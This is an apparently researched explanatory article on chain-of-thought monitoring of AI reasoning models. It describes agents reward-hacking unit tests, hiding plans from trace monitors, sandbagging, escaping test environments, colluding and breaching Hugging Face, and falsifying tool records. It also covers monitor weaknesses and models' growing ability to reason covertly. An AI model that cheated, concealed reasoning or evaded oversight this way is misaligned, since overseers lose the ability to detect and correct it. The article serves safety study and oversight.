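R1's 39% is compatible with Chua and Evans' 59%, which is for a single cue; R1 did worse on their other cues. Young then tested the six kinds of hint on 12 openly available reasoning models, covering 498 questions and 41,832 runs. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. The rate also depends on how acknowledgement is judged. In related work, Young applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases, and the resulting rates spanned 12.9 percentage points. It therefore makes little sense to quote a single percentage for the faithfulness of reasoning models.

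Results for particular kinds of hint may matter more to an overseer than the average. Meek, Sprejer and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* that, on a cue offering unethically obtained information, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 43.8 percentage points higher than the older, non-reasoning Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and R1 scored 32.8 points higher than DeepSeek-V3. These gaps were among the largest they measured, and the cue was the one that most resembles misconduct. Young also describes a study by Cornish and Rogers in which R1, solving logic puzzles, acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. One possible explanation is that a harmful hint conflicts with the model's own working, so the model has to discuss it to resolve the conflict, while a helpful hint agrees with the working and needs no discussion.

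### Hints that take work to use

The serial-depth argument shows a weakness in all these tests. A model can use a hint such as "a professor thinks the answer is D" with so little computation that it doesn't need to write anything about it. A low score on such hints shows that models don't always mention what influences their answers, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they could carry out a complicated plan without writing it down.

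METR, the evaluation group formerly called ARC Evals, tested harder clues in August 2025, giving models questions they couldn't answer without them. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that when a model needed its chain of thought to use a clue, the trace almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to detect this.

Suppose a physics question comes with a short computer program whose output is the answer. To use this clue, the model has to follow the program line by line and keep track of its variables, so a monitor would see it working through a program when it should be doing physics. The model might never mention that the program influenced its answer, in which case Chua and Evans' test would count it as unfaithful. It would still meet METR's standard, which was whether a monitor could detect the use of the clue. The two sets of results therefore differ partly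 because they counted different things, and METR's standard is closer to an overseer's job.

METR said "almost", which allows for the failures that Bürger and colleagues found even where a model had to write out its reasoning. When a clue takes many steps to decode, the written reasoning shows many of them, but an influence that merely tips the model towards one line of reasoning may not show up at all, however long the reasoning is.

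### What the answer leaves out

Young's companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, tested whether the same 12 models' final answers disclose as much as their traces. It took 10,506 cases in which a model chose the wrong option that a hint had pointed to, and searched the trace and the answer separately for words connected with the hint, such as "professor" or "unauthorized".

| Hint words in the trace | Hint words in the answer | Cases | Share |
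|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| Yes | No | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| No | Yes | 48 | 0.5% |
| No | No | 1,236 | 11.8% |

In 55.4% of all these cases, only the trace mentioned the hint. When the trace did mention it, the answer left it out 63% of the time. In 11.8% of all the cases, neither the trace nor the answer mentioned the hint, so a monitor reading everything the model wrote would still have found no sign of it.

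Often the answer was just a letter, which isn't much of a deception in reply to a multiple-choice question. Asked about lung anatomy, Step-3.5-Flash correctly worked out in its trace that the answer was A, noted that the supposed answer key gave C, decided to go with C, and replied "C". Other cases are harder to excuse. On a question about urinary catheters, R1 recognised in its trace that the medical evidence favoured option B, but its answer defended the hinted option D with a physiological mechanism that appeared nowhere in the trace. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93% of its traces and in none of its 819 answers. In one trace it planned what to leave out of its explanation "to avoid confusion".

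The paper hypothesises that the model keeps whatever is useful in its trace because the trace helps it get its reward, while it learns to give answers that look clean. This fits the training procedure, but R1 and Qwen3.5-27B usually mentioned the hint in their answers as well as in their traces, which suggests that the pattern isn't inevitable.

Both percentages are rough because they rely on keyword matching to detect admissions. A trace may contain "source" or "pattern" for an unrelated reason, or describe the hint in words that weren't on the list. The selected cases can also include ones where the model would have picked the same wrong option without the hint, so it was accurate not to mention it. But the imbalance between 5,820 cases and 48 is too large for these problems to explain.

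### Complete explanations and useful evidence

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2025), Barez, Wu and colleagues make the fullest case against trusting these traces. They argue that a trace explains a decision only if its reasoning is sound, the decision depends on it, and it discloses all the relevant causes. They think current traces often fail each of these conditions.

In one of their examples, a model calculates the long side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value of 13 in the next step without comment. The correct figure must have come from computation that the trace doesn't show. In another, Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Researchers who followed the model's internal activity found that it combined ordinary addition with something like a memorised table of approximate sums. When they asked the model how it had got the answer, it described carrying the one.

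Barez and colleagues think the architecture makes such gaps likely. A transformer runs many computations in parallel, and several may lead to the same answer, but a trace has to present a single sequence of steps. If the model has memorised the square root of 144 and can also calculate it, a trace that shows the calculation describes at best one cause of the answer. Deleting that step may not change the answer, because the model can still recall it.

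They are right that people rely on traces for more than this. They estimate that about a quarter of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought treated them as a way to interpret the model. Among papers on autonomous systems, 17 out of 27 did. An engineer investigating why a self-driving car hit a cyclist could waste weeks if the trace read "no obstacles ahead" when the vision system had registered the cyclist but misclassified them as a sign.

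Monitoring, however, requires less of a trace than explanation does. The trace only has to differ often enough between misbehaviour and honest work. To flag the billing agent from the first section, a monitor needs the line about changing the expected totals, but not an accurate account of how the model parsed the code. According to Young's summary, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI argued that traces can be highly informative in this way despite being unfaithful. Barez and colleagues accept that an incomplete trace may still give enough insight for a particular task, which could include monitoring. Monitoring also doesn't require the soundness they ask for, because a bad argument for cheating can be as informative as a good one. The addition example concerns an explanation the model gave afterwards, which is closer to the shoppers' account of the stockings than to thinking aloud.

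Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of agents cheat, and that an incriminating line appears in the reasoning traces of 60% of cheating agents and 1% of honest ones. Finding the line raises the chance that an agent is cheating from 1% to about 38%. Not finding it lowers the chance only to 0.4%, so treating a clean trace as proof of innocence is the mistake that Barez and colleagues warn about.

The reply also depends on misbehaviour showing up in the trace reasonably often, and the early evidence on this conflicted. Chen and colleagues studied models that learned to exploit hints for reward during reinforcement learning. According to Young, the models mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time, so a monitor would have found almost nothing. Yet OpenAI, training a model in the same class as o1 and o3-mini, found that such models commonly stated a plan to subvert a task, in words as plain as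 "Let's hack". The difficulty of the cheating may account for some of the difference, since copying a hint takes one step and getting round a task may take a plan.

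## How much misbehaviour does reading the trace catch?

In most published tests, a monitor catches more misbehaviour when it can read an agent's reasoning as well as its actions. How much it catches overall varies more from test to test. The best-documented failure so far happened in evaluations where nobody was running such a monitor.

### Catching cheats during training

In *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI describe testing a CoT monitor on a reasoning model while they were training it. The model received a partly written code repository and an instruction to make all the unit tests pass. It alternated between writing out its reasoning and taking actions, such as opening or editing a file. The task resembles the invented billing example, except that this model was still learning, so any trick that earned a reward would become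 more common.

The Decoder's *Suppressing AI's bad thoughts just teaches it to scheme in private* describes a case where the agent realised that the tests checked only whether a function reported success, so it wrote one that always reported it. In another case, it built an empty imitation of a data-analysis library and replaced 19 project files with non-working copies until the tests passed. Two other hacks worked in nearly all the training environments, and the agent used them more and more until the researchers noticed and fixed the bugs that allowed them.

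The monitor was GPT-4o, an ordinary language model, with a simple prompt. One version saw only the agent's actions, such as its commands and code changes, while the other also saw its reasoning. OpenAI plotted how often both versions caught a hack and how often only one did. The version with the reasoning caught almost every hack that the other caught, along with many that the other missed. The chart leaves out hacks that both missed, so it shows that the trace helped but not what share of all hacks the monitor caught.

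A weaker model can monitor the trace because reading a plan is easier than checking the work. Finding a bug planted in 10,000 lines of code may take a programmer as good as the author. Recognising a sentence about skipping the tests takes much less skill. OpenAI expects the trace to become more valuable as agents' actions grow more complex.

This advantage depends on the trace containing such a sentence. Adding the trace can also make a monitor miss more misbehaviour, as the British test in the first section showed.

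### Why OpenAI advises against rewarding a clean trace

Baker and colleagues trained an agent whose reward they lowered whenever a monitor found a plan to cheat in its trace. The agent cheated less than one trained without the penalty, and it completed more tasks honestly. But the monitor missed almost all of the cheating that remained, because the agent no longer revealed its intention in the trace.

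For example, this can happen under a simplified scoring scheme in which an attempt earns one point if the tests pass and loses one point if the monitor flags the trace.

| Attempt | Reward without the penalty | Reward with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Solves the task honestly | 1 | 1 |
| Cheats and writes about it | 1 | 0 |
| Cheats without writing about it | 1 | 1 |
| Fails honestly | 0 | 0 |

The penalty makes open cheating no better than failing, but silent cheating still earns the same reward as an honest solution. On tasks the model can solve, training can therefore favour honest work, which may explain the improvement. On tasks it can't solve, only silent cheating earns any reward. Some attempts will leave out the plan to cheat by chance, and training will make such attempts more common even if the model isn't trying to deceive anyone.

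In this experiment the monitor read only the trace, because the researchers wanted to study pressure on the trace by itself. In the example OpenAI published, the penalty had removed the evidence from the trace, but the agent's code change visibly disabled a test, so someone reading the agent's actions could still have caught the misbehaviour. Such a penalty would do more damage where the trace contains the only clear evidence.

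The developer also can no longer tell whether the penalty worked, because the number of flags falls whether the model has stopped cheating or has only stopped writing about it. OpenAI therefore recommended that developers avoid strong pressure on the traces of their most advanced reasoning models. It urged extreme caution even with light pressure, although light pressure had improved both performance and behaviour in its experiments. If a company wants to show users a trace that follows its policies, it can have a separate model summarise or clean up the original.

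Developers can still act on what a monitor finds. When Baker's team fixed the bugs behind the two widespread hacks, those hacks stopped earning rewards whether or not the agent wrote about them. Fixing the task this way gives the model no particular incentive to leave hacks out of its reasoning.

### Thirteen tests of monitorability

Baker's experiment covered one kind of misbehaviour in one kind of task. In December 2025 Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI published a much broader set of tests in a paper called *Monitoring Monitorability*. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) summarises the work, which consists of 13 evaluations in 24 environments. In each, a monitor tries to work out some fact about a model's behaviour. The fact may be entirely innocent, such as which theorem the model used. The evaluations come in three designs:

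- **Intervention tests** change something in the task, for example by adding a hint. The monitor has to find evidence in the trace that the change affected the model's behaviour.
- **Process tests** use problems with only a few valid solutions, which human experts list in advance. The monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
- **Outcome-property tests** look at behaviour that researchers can check independently, such as cheating on a coding task. The monitor has to predict whether it happened.

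An incomplete trace can still score well on these tests. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a long multiplication that leaves out the step 2 × 2 = 4, which a monitor can still follow if it knows that fact.

The researchers score monitorability with a measure called g-mean², the square of the geometric mean of two rates. One is the catch rate, c, and the other is the share of innocent cases that the monitor correctly lets through, which is 1 minus the false-alarm rate, f. So

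g-mean² = c × (1 − f).

Suppose an agent cheats in 50 runs and works honestly in 100. A monitor flags 40 of the cheating runs and 5 of the honest ones, so its catch rate is 0.8 and its false-alarm rate is 0.05. Its score is the catch rate times the share of honest runs it leaves unflagged, or 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. A monitor that flags every run or no runs scores 0, and one that flags runs by tossing a coin would score about 0.25.

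Intervention tests, like the earlier hint experiments, need an adjustment for answers the model would have given anyway. If the model gives the hinted answer 20% of the time without the hint and 80% of the time with it, the hint accounts for (0.8 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 75% of the hinted answers.

The score doesn't depend on how common misbehaviour is. This makes it useful for comparing models that misbehave at different rates, but a poor guide to how a monitor would do in deployment. In the first section's table, the same monitor scores 0.76 at all three base rates, but only about 0.60 at the higher threshold that made most of its flags correct. A company with few human reviewers might reasonably choose the higher threshold despite its lower score.

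### What makes a model easier to monitor

In almost every setting Guan's team tested, monitors did substantially better with the chain of thought than with actions and final outputs alone. OpenAI judged most leading reasoning models to be fairly monitorable. One clear exception was Scruples, a test for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Chua and Evans had also found that models almost never mentioned in their traces that they were changing an answer because the user had questioned it.

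Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor, so the researchers tried to get more reasoning from a model after it had answered by asking follow-up questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" This helped, especially when the model had originally reasoned only briefly. It helped less when the monitor could see only the model's reply to the question, which suggests that the new reasoning contained evidence of misbehaviour that the reply left out. OpenAI called these results preliminary.

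In two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs, monitorability rose at first and then changed little. This is some evidence against the prediction, made in the comments on Lanham's post, that rewarding correct answers would change the language of the reasoning until people couldn't follow it. But two runs can't rule out a decline with much more training.

Less reassuringly, Guan's team found that larger models tended to be harder to monitor than smaller ones that performed equally well, probably because larger models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. The team trained a family of models, varying the computing power used in pretraining, the initial stage of learning to predict text, by a factor of about 100. They then gave every model the same reinforcement learning tasks in mathematics, science and coding.

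A developer can partly avoid this by running a smaller model for longer. It may do nearly as well as a larger model that reasons only briefly, and it gives the monitor more to read. But the developer pays for extra computing and accepts slightly weaker performance, and users may have to wait longer. OpenAI calls these drawbacks a monitorability tax. The size of the tax is uncertain, because the team trained each model only once and the medium-sized one didn't fit the trend.

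More capable models were generally better monitors. Giving a monitor more time to reason also improved its predictions, and they improved faster when it could read the chain of thought than when it saw only actions and answers. A company could therefore use a fairly weak monitor for routine reading and use more compute on the cases that look suspicious.

### A decline that turned out to be noise

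In April 2026, Guan and colleagues reported that an apparent decline in monitorability came from how they had selected the data. The decline had appeared late in a large training run, on a test for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly), and could have meant that the model was learning to hide sandbagging.

For each question, they sampled the model 30 times with an intervention meant to cause sandbagging and 30 times without it, then kept the questions where the behaviour was more common with the intervention. But chance alone produces such differences. A model might get a question wrong 15 times without the intervention and 17 times with it, even if the intervention does nothing. If the intervention had no effect on any question, roughly half the questions could still be kept. A monitor would correctly find no sandbagging in those traces, but the score would count this as a failure.

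The corrected method uses 18 samples from each condition to decide whether a question's effect is large enough to trust, and the other 12 to calculate the score. Using separate samples keeps a chance result from both qualifying a question and inflating its measured effect. From about step 600 of the training run, fewer than 10% of the questions passed the check, so the researchers reported no score for those steps.

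The correction removed the evidence of a decline, but it left too little real sandbagging to tell whether the model had stayed easy to monitor. OpenAI expects this problem to become more common as models behave better in tests, because researchers can't estimate a catch rate without examples of misbehaviour.

### Can a monitor tell when an argument is wrong?

When an agent writes that it plans to skip the tests, the monitor only has to understand the sentence. Its job is harder when the trace contains a bad argument but no admission. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* tested the second case with physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult problems.

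Three models wrote 237 solutions in numbered steps. Physicists and AI models looked for the first false statement in each, and the lead author settled disagreements. Of the solutions, 130 were sound, 83 had a wrong final answer, and 24 reached the right answer but contained an error. Those 24 resemble reward hacking in one respect, since the result looks fine and only the process is faulty.

Eight models then acted as monitors. The table gives results for five of them when they had no access to the correct answer. The study's own measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the two rates, which is 50% for a monitor that guesses. The g-mean² column is the product of the two rates.

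| Monitor | Flawed solutions flagged | Sound solutions passed | Balanced accuracy | g-mean² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 97% | 8% | 53% | 0.08 |
| Qwen3-32B | 68% | 38% | 53% | 0.26 |
| Grok 4.3 | 43% | 84% | 63% | 0.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77% | 82% | 80% | 0.63 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 73% | 96% | 84% | 0.70 |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash caught the most errors because it flagged nearly everything. The eight monitors averaged 64% balanced accuracy. The monitors identified the step with the first error in only 26% of the flawed solutions, although the human and AI checkers often disagreed about which step that was.

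When the researchers gave the monitors the correct answer, average balanced accuracy rose to 80%. But nearly all the improvement in catching errors came from solutions with a wrong final answer, which a monitor could flag without reading the argument. For the 24 flawed solutions that reached the right answer, the catch rate didn't improve and may have fallen slightly. A program that only compared final answers would have reached 89% balanced accuracy on this set while missing all 24.

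The researchers then left the solutions unchanged and gave the monitors a false "correct" answer. When it matched a solution's own wrong answer, the monitors' flagging rate for these flawed solutions was 66 percentage points lower than with the true answer and 39 points lower than with no answer. When the false answer contradicted a sound solution, the flagging rate rose by 58 points. In 83% of those new false alarms, the monitor explained the mismatch by reporting a nonexistent error in a step in the middle of the solution.

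The strongest monitors were also vulnerable. Claude Fable 5 flagged 83% of the flawed solutions when it had no answer to check them against, but only 19% when it had a false answer that matched theirs. Seeing that code passes its tests might influence a code monitor in a similar way, although the study didn't examine this.

The errors were honest mistakes, and most of the 24 hidden ones had little effect on the argument. Only two solutions reached the right answer without a valid argument for it. The study doesn't show how often a monitor would catch deliberate sabotage. But it is a reason to distrust high scores from tests where the monitor knows the right answer, because an overseer often won't know it. It also suggests that monitors will be better at recognising stated intentions than at finding a subtle flaw in a long technical argument.

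### What OpenAI was monitoring

By April 2026, Guan and colleagues could describe CoT monitoring as a practical safeguard that OpenAI already used on its reasoning models and internal agents. But its coverage had a large gap. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated monitoring on employees' use of coding agents rather than on research workloads, such as training runs and evaluations. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were taking part in cybersecurity evaluations.

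Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring to all frontier reinforcement learning runs and evaluations, and to internal use of Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI says it aims to cover every workload where a model can use tools. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

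In May 2026, METR published a review based partly on non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, it documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, sometimes trying to hide what they had done. We can't calculate a catch rate from this count because it leaves out incidents that nobody noticed.

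### What the traces revealed about the Hugging Face agents

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) argued that reasoning traces could help people find the causes of agent incidents. The Hugging Face case gave investigators an unusually large opportunity to use them this way. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, researchers at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI studying the incident. Their joint report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published on 26 August 2026, drew on about 1,300 transcripts with the original reasoning and on the messages that agents had sent one another.

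They found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. The agents' messages and actions could establish much of this without the reasoning, but the traces were especially useful for working out why the agents had done it.

Many agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. They also believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts to check whether they had solved the tasks in the intended way. OpenAI wasn't using such a scorer, but the belief explains why agents that had already found a way to produce the expected answers kept looking for ways to make their success appear legitimate. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents broke in mainly to learn how the scorer worked, though someone who saw only the break-in might reasonably have assumed they were there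 to steal answers.

OpenAI's own account puts more weight on the search for solutions. It describes the agents as looking for answers online and the Hugging Face attack as an attempt to find or steal them. In both accounts the agents were cheating on the evaluation, but the accounts differ on the immediate purpose of the attack. Investigators had the original reasoning but still had to interpret it.

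The traces also helped show what the agents knew and whom they meant to deceive. Many recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task but joined because they thought it would help the group. At least 20% expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. In the cases the investigators saw, the stated aim was to fool the automated scorer, not human reviewers. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified records of tool use, though as far as the investigators could tell, these were all small tests. A record of actions can therefore be misleading too, which is a reason to give a monitor both the actions and the reasoning.

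OpenAI also used its models' reasoning to review millions of earlier training and evaluation runs. Its report describes how cheating increased over the training runs that contributed to the incident. In one of those runs, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed fairly constant, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data they weren't supposed to, rose sharply. So the traces contained evidence of the problem before the attack, but OpenAI assembled much of it only afterwards.

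Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, and the three investigators relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. This cost an estimated $400,000, or roughly $300 per transcript if all of it went on reading transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack. The investigators found that it made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying. They saw no specific case of it lying in its analysis but weren't confident that they would have noticed.

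Wijk and colleagues could say a lot about how the agents reasoned during the attack, but their investigation didn't cover OpenAI's safeguards or assess why the company had failed to stop it. Almost all their data also came from 7 July or later.

### Warnings before the alarm

OpenAI had several opportunities to notice the problem earlier. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and gaining internet access it wasn't supposed to have. On 27 June, a security tool flagged unusual network activity, and responders traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation whose agents were using an improvised message board. On-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, OpenAI found that agents had compromised an internal service, and the company took the service offline. It resumed cybersecurity evaluations two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs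 weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew attention to these missed signals when OpenAI released its report.

The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI began to uncover its agents' role only after a security tool raised another alert on 19 July, and it made the connection the next day. The alert was based on unusual activity on OpenAI's systems, not on the agents' reasoning.

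OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring system. Business Today reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This makes it plausible that a CoT monitor would have given staff enough time to intervene. But OpenAI built the expanded system after studying the incident, so the replay tested it on a case its designers already knew. A fuller test would also measure how often it raises false alarms during harmless evaluations. The DNS case in September is better evidence of the system's speed, because the monitors flagged that case during the training run.

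An early alert helps only if someone acts on it. In June, staff looked into a warning and let the evaluation continue. OpenAI's new 30-minute rule addresses this by making a pause the default when staff are unsure.

METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August to examine the monitoring system itself, and they published a summary in October. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this. They had examined the system as it stood on or before 21 July, while OpenAI was already expanding it.

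The reviewers also estimated that the system could have covered 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic from models at least as powerful as GPT-5.5, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*. Help Net Security's June figure of about 99.9% was for internal coding traffic, so the two numbers may not measure the same thing.

Even a good monitor misses misbehaviour in traffic it doesn't read. If it reads 75% of the traffic and catches 80% of the misbehaviour there, it catches 60% of the total. If it reads 94%, it catches about 75%. Both totals assume that agents misbehave equally often in monitored and unmonitored traffic.

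## How long will reasoning traces stay readable?

Most of the evidence that chain-of-thought monitoring works comes from models that wrote long traces and had little ability to change them on request. In March 2026, OpenAI and researchers at several universities published measurements suggesting that models still had little control over their traces. Six months later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which controlled its traces much better than its predecessors did.

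### Can a model reason to order?

CoT controllability is a model's ability to follow instructions about how to write its reasoning. Researchers measure it as the share of traces in which the model does so. A model with this ability could in principle also shape its traces to mislead a monitor.

OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* describes the March study, which introduced CoT-Control, an open-source test with over 13,000 tasks. Each task combines a problem from an existing test, such as a science question or a software repair, with one instruction about the trace. The model might have to avoid certain words, write only in lowercase or add a given word to every sentence.

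These instructions are a proxy for a harder test of whether a model with hidden aims could keep those aims out of its trace. If a model can't avoid the word "chromosome" while working on a genetics question, it probably can't reason at length about disabling a safeguard without mentioning the safeguard.

The researchers tested 13 reasoning models. OpenAI reports scores of 0.1% to 15.4% for the "current frontier" models among them. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that most models scored below 10%, but gives a higher maximum of 36.1%, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Shivam's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* includes that model among the 13. The two maxima may differ because OpenAI didn't count Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was already a year old, as current.

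The low scores weren't due to models misunderstanding the instructions. The Decoder reports that the same models succeeded between 37.8% and 69.3% of the time when they had to control their final answers. The researchers once told GPT-5.2 to avoid the word "XOR". It used the word several times, wrote in its trace that it had, and then used it four more times.

In two families of openly released models, larger models had somewhat more control, though the effect weakened at the largest sizes. Control fell when models reasoned for longer, and also during reinforcement learning. One model with 7 billion parameters lost more than nine-tenths of its score while training on mathematics. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores by at most four percentage points. An automated search found prompts that worked on the tasks used in the search, but they helped little with new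 kinds of instruction.

OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to be a major threat to monitoring at the time. It also admitted that nobody knew why the scores were so low or whether they would stay low, and promised to publish a score with each new frontier model as an early warning.

### GPT-6 Astra

The warning came in September, when OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time on traces between 750 and 1,250 tokens long. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 16.1% of the time, and the earlier GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7%. Short traces are much easier to control, so these figures shouldn't be compared directly with the overall scores from March. Astra's advantage held across three sets of questions and eight kinds of instruction.

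In one example, the models had to solve a physics problem while alternating capital and small letters throughout the trace. GPT-5.5 spent much of its trace discussing whether to follow this instruction and then reasoned normally. Sol cut its reasoning down to a mostly symbolic calculation. Astra wrote out a full derivation in alternating letters. All three got the right answer.

For another question, Astra was told to name the official known as the "masked man on the white horse" while thinking about anything else. Its trace describes sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug near the window, yet its answer was correct. Recalling a name doesn't require written steps, so the architecture didn't force Astra to write about the question in its trace.

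AISI also tested Astra, and OpenAI published AISI's results in the card. Astra followed such instructions in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for Sol, though control fell sharply over longer reasoning. We can't compare these percentages directly with OpenAI's, because the card doesn't give the lengths of AISI's traces, but both sets of tests show a large rise in control.

OpenAI was still investigating why control had risen. It was fairly confident that it hadn't put significant direct pressure on the traces during training, and quite confident that changes to the architecture weren't the cause. It found that Astra's control increased during reinforcement learning, which hadn't happened with its previous models. The researchers had seen the opposite in the small mathematics model in March, so that result didn't hold for a much larger model.

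### What the monitor lost

Controllability concerns what a model can do when asked. OpenAI also ran Guan and colleagues' monitorability tests, in which the model isn't asked to hide anything. A monitor that read only the trace did worse on Astra than on Sol for most lengths.

Much of the decline comes from Astra writing less. With both models set to medium reasoning effort, Astra's traces were substantially shorter than Sol's and more often empty or nearly empty. When OpenAI compared longer traces of equal length, the gap largely closed on three of the tests.

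It stayed open on two others. In a test involving a patient's opinion, the researchers' change to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but the trace didn't mention the change and gave what looked like an independent reason. Turpin and colleagues had found the same sort of omission in prompted models in 2023. On coding tasks that are impossible to complete honestly, Astra's shorter traces often described a workaround as ordinary tidying of the code, while Sol more openly described it as getting round a restriction. OpenAI didn't take this as proof of deliberate concealment, but the monitor had less evidence to use.

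A monitor that saw only actions and answers did better on Astra than on Sol. Some of this improvement was real, since on two tests Astra's answers more often mentioned what had influenced them. On another test, both models smuggled out the same confidential figures, and the monitor did better only because Astra hid them less skilfully. When the monitor saw both the trace and the actions, as OpenAI's production system does, it again did worse on Astra at most lengths.

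When OpenAI instructed the models to hide misbehaviour, Astra was considerably better than Sol at evading monitors, especially those that read only the trace.

OpenAI also looked for a limit to this ability. It asked the models to secretly solve mathematics problems during a coding job, choosing problems that took Astra at least 1,000 tokens. Neither model could solve them without a monitor noticing. OpenAI concluded that Astra can't hide reasoning it needs inside unrelated text, so the risk may mostly be limited to misbehaviour that needs no written reasoning. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* considers this more confident than the evidence allows, because it is easier for a test to show that a model has a skill than that it lacks one.

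Even if OpenAI is right, the range of tasks that models can do without written reasoning has grown. AISI gave models competition mathematics problems and made them answer at once. It then estimated how long a problem could take a person before the model's success rate fell to 50%. The estimate was 3.6 minutes for Sol and 30.9 minutes for Astra, almost nine times as long. AISI cautioned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its figure. OpenAI's tests also showed a large increase, including on tasks where the model must immediately give a number and so can't move its working into the answer. By comparison, a person would take perhaps a minute to make the billing agent's decision to change three expected values.

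AISI could usually understand Astra's traces, but they were more compressed than those of the two earlier models and contained more unclear phrases, some of which would make sense to a reader who knew the context. AISI saw early signs that the reasoning became harder to read in the later turns of a long task. It hadn't been able to complete its tests on agents, and it made no claim about how monitorable Astra was overall.

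Traces also help evaluators tell whether a model suspects it is being tested. Apollo Research found such suspicions in 41.1% of Astra's samples at one effort setting, compared with 27.7% of GPT-5.5's. Apollo therefore decided that Astra's low rate of misbehaviour in its tests was not substantial evidence about how the model would behave elsewhere. If models stop writing down these suspicions, evaluators will miss this reason to doubt low rates of misbehaviour.

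OpenAI released Astra partly because it seemed better behaved. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks from inside the company, a monitor raised 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol. These counts aren't directly comparable, because the monitor might miss more of Astra's misbehaviour if Astra's reasoning is harder to read. But for missed cases alone to explain the difference, the share of serious misbehaviour the monitor caught would have to be less than half as large for Astra as for Sol. That seems unlikely for misbehaviour like deleting data or disabling a safeguard, which is visible in the model's actions.

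### More passes through the same layers

Two days before the release, *The Information* reported that Astra used a technique called recurrent depth. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, says the claim came from an anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development.

In an ordinary transformer, a late layer's result can get back to the first layer only through a written token. A model with recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, feeds the output of some layers back into the same layers before it writes the next token, so later layers' results can reach earlier ones without being written down. If a 60-layer model runs its whole stack twice per token, it does 120 layers of work in a row with no readable step in between. Its serial depth rises from the 4,920 calculated in an earlier section to about 9,840.

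Repeating layers adds computation without adding weights to store. Hashim explains that this lets a company get more performance from a smaller, cheaper model.

How much the extra depth matters depends on the problem. If each step needs the one before and there is no shortcut, as with repeated squaring, twice the depth allows about twice as many silent steps. The five cups are different because a model can combine swaps in pairs. The construction in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* uses four more layers each time the number of swaps doubles:

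| Layers in a row | Most swaps the construction can handle |
|---|---|
| 60 | 8,192 |
| 120 | about 268 million |
| 240 | about 288 quadrillion |

No model accepts inputs that long, and training may not find the right weights. Still, the table shows why "only twice as deep" isn't necessarily a small change.

A fixed number of loops still limits how long a hidden chain of reasoning can be, and any longer chain has to pass through the text. A more drastic design would carry the model's internal state from one token to the next without turning it into a word, so the hidden chain could grow with the length of the text. Researchers call reasoning in a form that people can't read "neuralese". Hashim describes the reported change as a very small but potentially significant step in that direction.

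OpenAI has confirmed less than *The Information* reported. Pachocki denied that Astra is a neuralese model and said its depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He didn't deny that it uses recurrence, and when Hashim asked for details, OpenAI referred him back to Pachocki's statement. The claim that Astra loops its layers therefore still depends on the anonymous source.

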